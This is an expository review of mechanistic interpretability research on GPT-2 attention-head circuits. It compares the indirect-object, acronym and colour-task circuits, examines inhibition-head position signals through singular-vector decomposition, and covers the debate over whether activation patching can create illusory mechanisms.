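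The researchers found that the eight heads are enough for the task. When they replaced every head's output with its average over the data set, the logit difference became negative. Restoring 8.11 alone raised it from about −1 to 2 for the third letter, and restoring all eight brought it back to the level of the full model or slightly above. They did not test completeness as Wang and colleagues did, or ablate the letter movers to look for backups, so other heads may be able to do the same job.

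The model has no earlier letter to guide it when it predicts the first one, so it must know which word comes first. García-Carrasco and colleagues expected it to get this from the positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text. But swapping these vectors between the first and third words hardly changed the letter movers' attention. Many heads also give some attention to the start of the text, and this share tends to shrink as the text gets longer, so it can indicate how far along a word is. When the researchers swapped the two words' shares in the relevant heads as well as their positional embeddings, 8.11's attention moved from the first word's initial to the third's.

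### Comparing the two circuits head by head

Five of the eight heads in the acronym circuit also belong to the IOI circuit.

| Head | Role in acronyms | Class in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 8.11 | Letter mover, the most important one | None |
| 9.9 | Letter mover | Name mover |
| 10.10 | Letter mover | Backup name mover |
| 11.4 | Letter mover | None |
| 5.8 | Moves information about the preceding initial | Fuzzy induction |
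| 4.11 | Previous-token | Previous-token |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | Previous-token |
| 1.0 | Previous-token | None |

The two circuits share five of their 29 distinct heads, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.17. The index is low mainly because one circuit is more than three times the size of the other. Eight heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would include 1.4 of the IOI circuit's heads on average, so an overlap of five is unlikely to be a coincidence.

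The match is weaker among the movers, where only 9.9 and 10.10 appear in both circuits. Name movers 9.6 and 10.0 are missing from the acronym circuit, and the most important letter mover, 8.11, is missing from the IOI circuit. Some of these differences may come from the methods. Wang and colleagues identified name movers by their direct effect on the output, while García-Carrasco and colleagues measured each head's total effect. Both groups also had to decide which effects were large enough to count, so a head missing from a circuit may still play a small part in the task.

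There is good evidence that head 9.9 matters in both tasks, since changing its output affects the answer in each. The evidence is also good for 2.2 and 4.11, although their effect on acronyms is small. It is less straightforward for 10.10, which does little for names as long as the name movers work but is one of the four main heads for letters in the undamaged model. "Backup" therefore describes only its role in the name task.

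If 9.9 and 10.10 perform the same operation in both tasks, they should copy letters as they copy names. García-Carrasco and colleagues passed the embedding of each capital letter through the letter movers' OV matrices and looked at which letters came out. For the four heads together, a letter with a leading space clearly raised the logits of the same letter with and without the space. They report no such pattern for input letters without a leading space. The heads can thus copy " C" as either " C" or "C", but they do not seem to copy every token equally well.

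This result is less specific than the copy score because it adds the four heads together. The researchers show only head 8.11 separately, and its pattern is faint, so much of the combined pattern must come from the other three. However, we can't tell from the sum how much comes from 9.9 or 10.10. The researchers also plotted attention against writing for 8.11 and found the same relationship that Wang and colleagues had found for names. Heads 9.9 and 10.10 probably perform the same copying operation in both tasks. Computing a copy score for each head on the letter tokens would be a simple way to confirm this.

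There is little sign that the same heads steer the movers in both tasks. In IOI, the four inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. None of them appears in the acronym circuit, where the letter movers depend on the last letter written and the position of each word. The two previous-token heads help steer the movers in both tasks, but through different paths. In IOI, they act through the induction heads and then the inhibition heads.

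Head 5.8 may be a closer link. When the model has just written "K", this head attends partly to "nee", the token that follows " K" in "Knee". Head 5.8 acts as an induction head in IOI, and an induction head would attend to "nee" here if it treated "K" and " K" as the same letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues do not make this connection. They also did not path-patch into the letter movers' queries, which would show whether 5.8 or any inhibition head affects where the letter movers attend.

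## GPT-2 Medium: one set of heads for names and for colours

Different groups traced the name and acronym circuits, so comparing the circuits also meant comparing the groups' methods. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, traced two tasks through one model with one procedure. It is therefore the most direct test of whether the same heads serve different tasks.

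The GPT-2 Medium study was a response to a common criticism of circuit analysis, that a circuit explains one task and little else. If a model had a separate mechanism for every task, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

The two tasks are IOI and a colour task called Colored Objects. GPT-2 Small performs poorly on the colour task, so the experiments use GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all. The two models were trained separately, so head 9.9 in GPT-2 Medium has no connection with head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small.

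### The colour task

Merullo and colleagues adapted the Colored Objects task from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt gives one solved example, then asks a similar question. A prompt in this format reads: "Q: On the table, I see a green mug, a brown leash, and a yellow ball. What color is the leash? A: Brown Q: On the table, there is a blue pen, a red bowl, and a purple cup. What color is the pen? A:". The right answer is blue.

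The researchers generated 1,000 such prompts from 17 household objects and eight colours. No colour or object appears twice in the same list. For path patching, they paired each prompt with a copy in which the question is about a different object from the list, for example the bowl instead of the pen. The two versions differ in a single word, so any difference in the model's activations comes from the change of object.

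The solved example is enough to show the model that it should answer with a colour. The model's top prediction is always one of the three colours in the second list, but it is the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three. On the name task, the model prefers the right name to the repeated one in all 1,000 sentences. The low accuracy on colours later allowed the researchers to test whether heads from the name circuit could correct the errors.

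In both tasks, the model has to choose among several earlier words, and a repeated word indicates which one. In the name task the repeated word is the wrong answer, while in the colour task it is "pen", which marks the item whose colour the model should give. A mechanism that detects repeats in both tasks would therefore have to steer the model away from the repeated word in the name task and towards a neighbouring word in the colour task.

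### The name circuit in a larger model

Merullo and colleagues first repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 Medium and found every class of head that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 Small. The inhibition heads in this model are 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. (One appendix lists 13.14 in place of 13.13.)

The main difference from GPT-2 Small is in the negative mover head, 19.1. It attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which improves the answer, whereas the negative movers in GPT-2 Small lower the correct name's logit. Head 19.1 has the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head in GPT-2 Medium.

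Path patching into this head's query identified 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9 as the heads that direct it, a mostly different set from those that direct the ordinary movers. This may be why the two kinds of mover attend to different names in GPT-2 Medium but to the same name in GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the separation might appear in larger models, but they did not test this.

### Movers that copy colours

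For the colour task, the researchers again worked backwards from the output. The heads with the largest direct effects are 15.14, which accounts for 28% of the logit difference, and 16.15, which accounts for 13%. Heads 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 also contribute significantly. All five are also mover heads in the name task, though their contributions differ between the tasks. For instance, 18.5 matters much more for names than for colours.

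The results so far show only that the same heads are important in both tasks. To test whether these heads also perform the same operation in both, the researchers used Wang and colleagues' plots of attention against output, with names in one task and colours in the other. The most important movers showed a positive relationship in both tasks, so they copy colours in much the same way as names. The acronym study had no such plot for a head that also belongs to the IOI circuit, so these plots are the first good evidence that a single head performs the same operation on two kinds of word.

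Head 19.15 copies words in both tasks, but it attends too readily to "brown", and to a lesser extent "orange", and promotes these words even when they are wrong. It does so even when "brown" appears only in the solved example, which the other mover heads almost never attend to. Many of the model's errors come from this head.

### Content gatherer heads

When the researchers path-patched into the movers' queries in the colour task, they found different heads from those in the name task: 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, with a smaller effect from 13.3. From the final colon, these heads attend mainly to the object in the question ("pen" in the example) and to the word "color". They write information about the question to the last position, where the movers can use it to form their queries. This directs the movers' attention towards a word to copy, rather than away from certain words as inhibition heads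 do.

Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherer heads, a term from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studies how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. In Chinchilla, "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right option and copy it, so they are mover heads in the sense used here. Three earlier heads, 19.51, 24.18 and 26.20, attend from the last position to the final words of the right option and influence the queries of the letter heads. Head 24.18 has only a small direct effect on the output but a very large total effect, as expected of a head that works by influencing other heads.

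The content gatherers in the two models have the same place in the circuit but attend to different text. In Chinchilla they attend to the text of the answer, so some earlier component must already have indicated which option is right, whereas in GPT-2 Medium they attend to the question, which states which object matters. Lieberum and colleagues did not establish how their content gatherers find the right option, and *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), which studies a similar kind of head in detail, lists this among the questions they left open. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) uses the similar name "gather head" for a different kind of head, which condenses a stretch of text, such as one answer option, into its last token and does not bring the information to the end of the prompt.

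Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content gatherers by blocking their attention from the last position to the question. If these heads supply all the information about which object the question names, the movers should choose at random among the three colours. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When the same was done to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9% on average. The model was only about 16 percentage points above chance to begin with, so blocking the content gatherers removed nearly all of its advantage over guessing.

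Blocking attention to the object word alone had much the same effect, as did setting the heads' outputs to zero. Blocking attention to "color" did no harm. But the prompt contains several other clues that the answer should be a colour, so the heads may still use the word.

### Detecting the repeated word

The researchers then used path patching into the content gatherers' values at "pen" to find which heads give them useful information there. They found duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3, which attend from the second "pen" to the first, or to the word just after it. They confirmed the types of these heads on random repeated sequences. Many of these heads also feed the inhibition heads in the name task.

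| Stage | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads, e.g. 6.4 and 9.3 | Largely the same heads |
| Steer the movers | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | Content gatherers 11.6, 11.7, 12.15, and weakly 13.3 |
| Change the output | Movers 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others; negative mover 19.1 | The same main movers with different weights; 19.1 almost inactive |

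Path patching shows the route information takes but not its content. The movers must attend to "blue", but the model processes text from left to right, so nothing stored at "blue" can record that a pen comes next. A query for "the word describing the pen" would therefore have nothing to match there. Two other kinds of query could work. The signal might give the position of the first "pen", so that the movers attend to the word just before it. Alternatively, an earlier head might have copied "blue" to the position of "pen", and the query could then specify blue itself. Merullo and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, although Wang and colleagues had done so for the inhibition heads.

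The inhibition heads are still active in the colour task. They attend partly to the three colours in the second list and partly to the answer of the solved example, which are reasonable targets for inhibition. But they spread their attention over all of these without favouring the wrong colours, so their signal does not help the mover heads copy the correct one. Replacing their outputs with those from the partner prompt improves the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so they slightly hurt performance. Head 19.1 gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt, a common pattern in inactive heads. It typically gives less than 5% to the relevant colours and contributes only about 1% of the logit difference.

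### Counting the shared heads

The most often quoted figure from this work is that 78% of the heads are common to the two circuits. Merullo and colleagues found 32 heads that belong to at least one of the circuits and 25 that belong to both, which gives a Jaccard index of 25/32, or 0.78. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the name circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the colour circuit. The name circuit therefore has 29 heads and the colour circuit 28. The Jaccard index for the name and acronym circuits in GPT-2 Small was 0.17.

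The researchers built each circuit from the top 2% of heads at each of the three stages of path patching. They chose 2% because it was the lowest cut-off that included the heads they had already identified in both tasks. Two per cent of the model's 384 heads is about eight, so three stages should give about 24 heads per circuit, a few fewer than the 28 and 29 that the count implies. They don't explain this gap, and they describe measuring overlap as a problem they have not solved. The exact percentage of overlap is therefore less certain than the finding that most of the important heads are the same.

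Merullo and colleagues did not compare the overlap with chance. Two independent random draws of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would share about 2.1 heads on average (29 × 28/384). The observed overlap is 25, almost twelve times as many.

A comparison matched by layer would be stricter. Duplicate-token heads must come before the heads that use their output, which must come before the movers, so both searches tend to find heads in the same parts of the model. If both circuits could draw only on the same 12 layers, they would share about 4.2 heads by chance, or about 8.5 if they could draw only on the same six. Both figures are far below 25, so the layer structure alone is unlikely to explain the overlap.

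When the researchers chose the colour task, they already knew it well from previous work and had noticed that solving it seemed to require a strategy similar to the one in the IOI circuit. This makes it a good test of whether reuse ever happens, but the 78% is not an estimate of how much two typical tasks share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise takes the result as evidence that reuse can occur and warns against presuming it in a new setting.

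### Repairing the colour circuit

On the colour task, the movers nearly always copy one of the three listed colours, but often the wrong one. In the name task, inhibition heads prevent such errors, which suggested a stronger test. If the connection from inhibition heads to movers also works for colours, giving the inhibition heads the right signal should make the movers copy the correct colour more often.

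Merullo and colleagues therefore overrode the attention of four heads at the last position: the inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 and the negative mover 19.1. They split each head's attention equally between the two wrong colours, which are "red" and "purple" in the example above. They left the heads' OV circuits and the rest of the model unchanged.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
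|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four heads | 93.7% |

Controlling all four heads corrected about seven out of every eight errors and introduced no new ones. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so it can lower the logits of "red" and "purple" without relying on other heads. The result for this head shows that it performs the same operation on colours as on names, although the model rarely uses it for colours.

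The inhibition heads help mainly through the movers. Head 12.3 also writes directly to the output, but too weakly to account for the improvement. If the circuit works as it does for names, the movers should now attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. The researchers tested this on the 496 prompts the model had answered correctly from the start, so that a change in accuracy could not affect the comparison. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

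Even when the researchers control all four heads together, these changes in attention must come from the inhibition heads. Head 19.1 can't influence where the five main movers attend, because they are all in layer 19 or earlier. Across the model, heads with a larger direct effect on the output before the intervention tended to gain more from it, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The intervention therefore acted mainly on the movers, as expected from the name circuit.

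The main limitation is that the experimenters supplied the answer. Knowing which two of the three colours are wrong is enough to identify the right one, and the model had failed to work this out on half the prompts. The 93.7% therefore does not measure how well GPT-2 Medium can solve the task. A signal carrying this information might have improved accuracy through many different heads, so the evidence for reuse comes from the response of the movers, which the researchers predicted from another task.

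Merullo and colleagues also report no comparison with random heads for the repair, though they made one for the content gatherers. If forcing three other heads from layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colours had the same effect on the movers, the inhibition heads would be less special than they appear. The repair also makes the inhibition heads put a combined 100% of their attention on two of the listed colours, far more than they normally do. The movers might respond differently to the weaker signals in an ordinary run.

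The same early heads detect the repetition in both tasks, but different heads convey it to the movers when the model runs normally. The repair shows that the inhibition heads could steer the movers in the colour task if they had a clean signal. However, replacing the inhibition heads' outputs helps slightly, which suggests that they don't steer the movers this way without intervention.

Merullo and colleagues guess that the model fails to use this mechanism because the information about which object the question names may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't read one another's outputs, so 12.3 can use what 11.6 and 11.7 have written but not what 12.15 writes. A deeper model might have more inhibition heads in later layers, and a model that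 passed through its layers twice could use the same heads the second time. The researchers did not test either idea.

### Tasks with less in common

An overlap can exceed chance just because some heads are useful in many tasks, so Merullo and colleagues also examined two tasks that they expected to have little in common with the others. In the greater-than task, the model completes a date range such as "The strike lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any ending above 41 is acceptable. In the capitals task, it completes sentences such as "The capital of France is".

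The greater-than circuit has 18 components, nine heads and nine MLPs. Its induction heads attend from the final "17" to the two digits that followed the first "17", and the MLPs do most of the comparison between numbers. The circuit shares three components (17%) with the name circuit, the induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9. It shares those three and head 14.14 with the colour circuit, or four components (22%). The researchers count 14.14 only as a colour mover, although another appendix lists it among the strongest name movers. Counting it as both would raise the overlap with the name circuit to four.

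The capitals circuit has 16 components: seven heads and nine MLPs. The heads attend from "is" to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris". Four of the seven heads (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) are also movers for names and colours. Most of the other components are MLPs, so only 25% of the 16 components are shared.

These percentages can't be compared with the 78%. The researchers divided the number of shared components by the size of the new circuit instead of by the number of distinct components in the two circuits combined. They also counted MLPs, which could not match anything in the name and colour circuits because the researchers had patched only attention heads for those tasks. To make all the comparisons consistent, the table below counts only heads and gives the Jaccard index for each pair.

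| Circuits compared | Shared heads | Expected by chance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and colours | 25 | 2.1 | 0.78 |
| Greater-than and colours | 4 | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| Greater-than and names | 3 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Capitals and colours | 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Capitals and names | 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

The name and colour tasks remain far more alike than any other pair. But even tasks chosen for their differences share four to eight times as many heads as expected by chance, so an overlap above chance is weak evidence that two tasks use the same mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, and that shared components need not reflect a shared algorithm. The attention plots and the repair experiment are stronger evidence that the name and colour tasks share a mechanism in GPT-2 Medium.

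The mover heads may perform a different operation in the capitals task. In the name task, a mover head attends to "Mary" and promotes "Mary", but in the capitals task it attends to "France" and promotes "Paris". It could still be copying if earlier MLPs have already written information about Paris at the position of "France", as the researchers suggest. Path patching gives this some support, since the heads' values depend on early MLPs, particularly the first. But the heads might instead convert the country into its capital themselves, and no experiment on GPT-2 Medium separates the two explanations. So although these heads are important in all three tasks, they clearly perform the same operation only in the name and colour tasks.

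Later work has found some of the same heads in factual tasks too. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) lists heads 16.2 and 21.12 of GPT-2 Medium for facts that link cities and countries, and 19.15 for facts about where people work. It classes all three as "task-specific". But 16.2 and 19.15 also move names and colours, so the label reflects the task in which researchers noticed them more than what the heads do.

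### Larger GPT-2 models

The overlap could be a property of GPT-2 Medium or of the tasks. Merullo and colleagues repeated the first stage of path patching on GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, and compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The two tasks share five of these heads in GPT-2 Large (21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17) and none in GPT-2 XL.

GPT-2 Large has 720 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, so two random lists of ten would share on average about 0.14 heads in the first model and 0.08 in the second. The overlap is well above chance in GPT-2 Large but no higher than chance in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, the two lists also come mostly from different layers, with nine of the ten heads for names in layers 35 to 42 and eight of the ten for colours in layers 21 to 33.

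The researchers then examined the name heads during the colour task, including those with little effect on the answer. In GPT-2 Large, all five shared heads act as movers. In GPT-2 XL, four of the ten name heads (35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4) act as movers in both tasks, and 39.9 acts as a negative mover in both. These heads can evidently copy or suppress colours as well as names, but other heads contribute more to choosing the colour.

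In GPT-2 XL, a head can perform the same operation in two tasks but matter much in only one of them.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more routes to the same answer, so two tasks are less likely to depend on the same heads. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) provides some independent support. Elhelo and Geva examined each head's weights without running the model, using a test similar to Wang and colleagues' copy score. In GPT-2 XL, they counted a head as name-copying if its top output was the name itself for at least 15% of the names on their list. By this lenient standard, 71 of the 1,200 heads copy names. With so many available, two tasks could easily rely on different heads.

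Only 35 heads in GPT-2 XL passed the same test on a list of common words, so at least 36 of the name-copying heads failed it. The lack of overlap may also arise because some of the heads that matter most for names copy words such as "blue" poorly, so the model has to use other movers for colours. Elhelo and Geva also found that smaller models tend to combine more operations in a single head. If that extends to copying different kinds of word, reuse would be more common in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 XL because it has fewer heads to divide the work among.

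The check on larger models is preliminary. It covers only the heads that write directly to the output, so it doesn't show whether the two tasks still share duplicate-token and induction heads, or whether inhibition heads could steer the colour movers. The top ten heads are also a smaller share of the heads in a larger model, and two tasks that spread their copying over dozens of heads might share many that rank lower. The results still give a researcher who has traced the name circuit in GPT-2 XL a reason to look for movers in the colour task, but little guidance about which heads those will be.

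## The signal that tells mover heads which list item to ignore

In GPT-2 Medium, the inhibition heads could steer the mover heads towards the right colour only when researchers forced the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours. That experiment did not show what signal the inhibition heads send. A signal meaning "ignore the second item" could work in any list, but one meaning "ignore John" would be useless in a sentence about colours. The best evidence about the signal comes from GPT-2 Small, where inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 steer the name mover heads.

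### Position matters more than identity

The inhibition heads send two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated them by altering the sentences in three ways. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", swapping the first two names inverts only the position signal, because John is still the repeated name but now comes first. Swapping them and also making Mary the giver inverts only the identity signal, because the repeated name is now Mary, who is in second place, as John was originally. Replacing all the names with random ones keeps the position signal but makes the identity signal irrelevant.

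The table shows the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one for each combination of signals in the inhibition heads' outputs.

| Identity signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six values with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 I

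Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and I is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted identity signal. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as identity. With random names, the position signal alone preserves 69% of the normal gap.

Wang and colleagues expect that the position signal mostly encodes the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, but they did not confirm this. The signal does not seem to encode the number of tokens from the start of the text. When they took the outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the mentions, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57, compared with 3.56).

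They traced the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering this signal in these heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The identity signal must therefore come from elsewhere, probably directly from the second "John", which the inhibition heads attend to.

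### Splitting a head's weights into parts

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these signals in the model's weights. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but each head works in an internal space of only 64. A singular value decomposition therefore splits a head's OV matrix into 64 parts:

W_OV = s₀u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ

The vectors v₀ to v₆₃ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are u₀ to u₆₃. When the head reads a vector x, part i computes the dot product of vᵢ and x, multiplies it by the strength sᵢ, and writes uᵢ scaled by the result. Each part is a matrix of rank one, so it responds to a single direction and can write only along a single line. The parts are numbered from zero, strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 8.6.

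To find which parts affect a later head, Merullo and colleagues used the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2021:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the matrix the earlier head writes with, W₂ is the matrix the later head reads with, and W₁W₂ applies one after the other. The bars around a matrix denote the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a signal that enters a mover head's query, W₂ is the mover's QK matrix. If W₁ is a single rank-one part, its strength sᵢ cancels out, so the score measures how sensitive the later head is to the direction uᵢ rather than how much the earlier head writes there.

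For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, since pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Scores for individual parts were much clearer. Part 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average part of head 8.6 for its connection to the query of name mover 9.9, and each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant part. Duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the inhibition heads mainly through two parts. However, the tested connection from a previous-token head to an induction head's key had no dominant part.

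They then deleted parts from the weights and measured how much more attention 9.9 gave to the right name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Deleting the dominant part of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though deleting the part in 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the dominant part of each inhibition head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the part each head writes most strongly lowered it to 0.04. The four dominant parts, out of 256 in total, therefore preserve nearly half of the effect, and they matter because 9.9 is sensitive to them, not because the inhibition heads write them most strongly. The rest of the effect must come from other parts, which may include the identity signal, since a single line can't easily distinguish a hundred names.

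A connection with a high score may go unused on a given task. Of all the parts of heads before layer 9, 8.3.0 has the highest score for 9.9's query, but deleting it changes the attention difference on names by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 attends from a verb to a noun that could be its object, giving about 35% of its attention to likely nouns and 5% to unlikely ones. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it directs 9.9's attention to words that would fit the context. When they strengthened its signal, 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had picked out rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the results varied between examples. If they are right, different heads guide the same mover's attention in different texts.

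### Why singular vectors might be meaningful

The decomposition works on any matrix, so its parts need not correspond to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, name *Talking Heads* among several studies that assumed such a correspondence without detailed justification.

Franco and colleagues tested the assumption in a small artificial model whose features they could observe directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while an attention head learned to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its top singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. The alignment also held for 20 pairs of features in a larger version with 100 features and 50 dimensions.

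Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular. In the artificial model, training made the features that mattered to the head nearly perpendicular, which reduced interference between them. Franco and colleagues proved that the match is exact when one pair matters and the features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when the overlap between features is small enough.

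They report evidence of alignment in GPT-2 and the Pythia family of language models. This makes the method in *Talking Heads* more plausible, but the support is indirect because the theory concerns QK matrices, while the inhibition signals come from parts of OV matrices.

### Setting the position signal by hand

Because each part writes along a line, a researcher can replace a head's output with any point on that line. Merullo and colleagues did this with part 8.10.1 on 200 name sentences, half with the repeated name first and half with it second. Moving the output one way along the line made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The inserted vector came from the weights, so it contained no information about the names in the sentence. Random heads did not have this effect.

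The position signal may also exist outside GPT-2. In Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, the researchers found an inhibition head, 6.6, that affects mover head 9.5 mainly through one part. Adding this part from the trained model to earlier training checkpoints strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting the part weakened the inhibition.

In ordinary web text, GPT-2 Small's inhibition heads often attend to earlier items in a list, for example when the model predicts what follows "serotonin, dopamine, and". Merullo and colleagues therefore tested the position signal on lists.

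### The Laundry List task

Each prompt in the Laundry List task has two sentences. The first names several objects to buy, such as a pencil, a leash and a steak. The second gives the order of purchase, and the model must supply the last object, the only one not yet repeated. The second sentence shuffles the objects and changes the wording, so an induction head can't solve the task just by continuing the first list. The researchers wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20, using 22 common objects.

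GPT-2 Small gets 64% right with three objects and about 51% with four, and its accuracy keeps falling as the list grows. It tends to name the last object in the first list whether or not that is the answer. Larger models also get worse with longer lists, but more slowly. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model performs well with up to about ten objects.

The inhibition heads are very active in this task and attend to the repeated objects. Moving one head's signal along its line, as in the name sentences, mostly made head 9.9 attend to either the first object or the last. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied the dominant parts of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, which gave them a three-dimensional space. They set each part to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, ran every prompt at each of the 9,261 points, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most.

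The space divides into regions, one for each place in the list. Each added object gets a wedge between the regions for the first and last objects. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges become small and start to break up. The researchers think this crowding helps explain why the model does worse on longer lists. They also think the model fails to move through the space well enough without help.

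The name sentences could not show whether the signal can select an item as well as exclude one, because with two names, ignoring one is the same as choosing the other. With eight objects, a point in the space makes head 9.9 favour one object over the other seven, so the signal can do both. It is less clear whether the signal encodes an item's rank in the list or its distance in tokens, because the two rise together in a regular list.

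In the final test, the researchers set the three parts to a point in the region for the correct object. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. Accuracy with eight objects reached about 51%, the same as the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The researchers do not report using separate prompts to map the regions and to test them, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

As in the colour repair, the experimenters supplied the answer, by intervening to indicate the right place in the list. With eight objects, the model still failed about half the time. The channel from inhibition heads to movers clearly exists in both tasks, but its capacity is limited.

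### Could the intervention create the mechanism it seems to find?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised a general objection to experiments that change a model's activations along chosen directions. The change can produce the expected behaviour through a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the model does not normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value never affects the output, and the second is zero in normal runs. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the hidden values from an input of 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In normal runs the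 input reaches the output only through the third value, even though the patch makes this direction appear to store the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the name sentences. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to transfer the position signal between sentences, although this MLP as a whole contributes little to the task. They then removed the component of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. Removing it should make no difference if the direction is genuine. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and removed the component that does not affect the name movers' queries. The table also includes Merullo and colleagues' result for their own parts.

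| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored component | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Inhibition parts from *Talking Heads* | 97.5% | 35% |

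A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model scores the wrong name higher than the correct one. Removing the disconnected component eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier components add at a position has to pass through it.

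Merullo and colleagues answer the objection by comparing their 97.5% with a baseline of −8%, but that baseline comes from patching the whole MLP. The harder comparison is with the misleading direction itself, which reached 46.7%. Merullo and colleagues' parts still do much better, and Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction independently supports a simple position signal that the inhibition heads write and the name movers read.

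In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that even a genuine direction can fail the test. In the small network, they patch along the third hidden value, which does carry the input. They calculate that removing the disconnected component leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

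That calculation leaves the remaining component at its shortened length. An ordinary patch along a direction requires rescaling it to length one, which gives an output of 5 again. But the misleading direction would pass the rescaled test too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The small network therefore illustrates the objection well but is poorly suited to determining whether the test works.

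Wu and colleagues' criticism of the measurements is stronger. A patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answer if the model was nearly undecided. They therefore count how often a patch changes the answer as predicted, and treat the 4.2% for the MLP direction as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in 2023 that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes about half of the logit difference can still matter.

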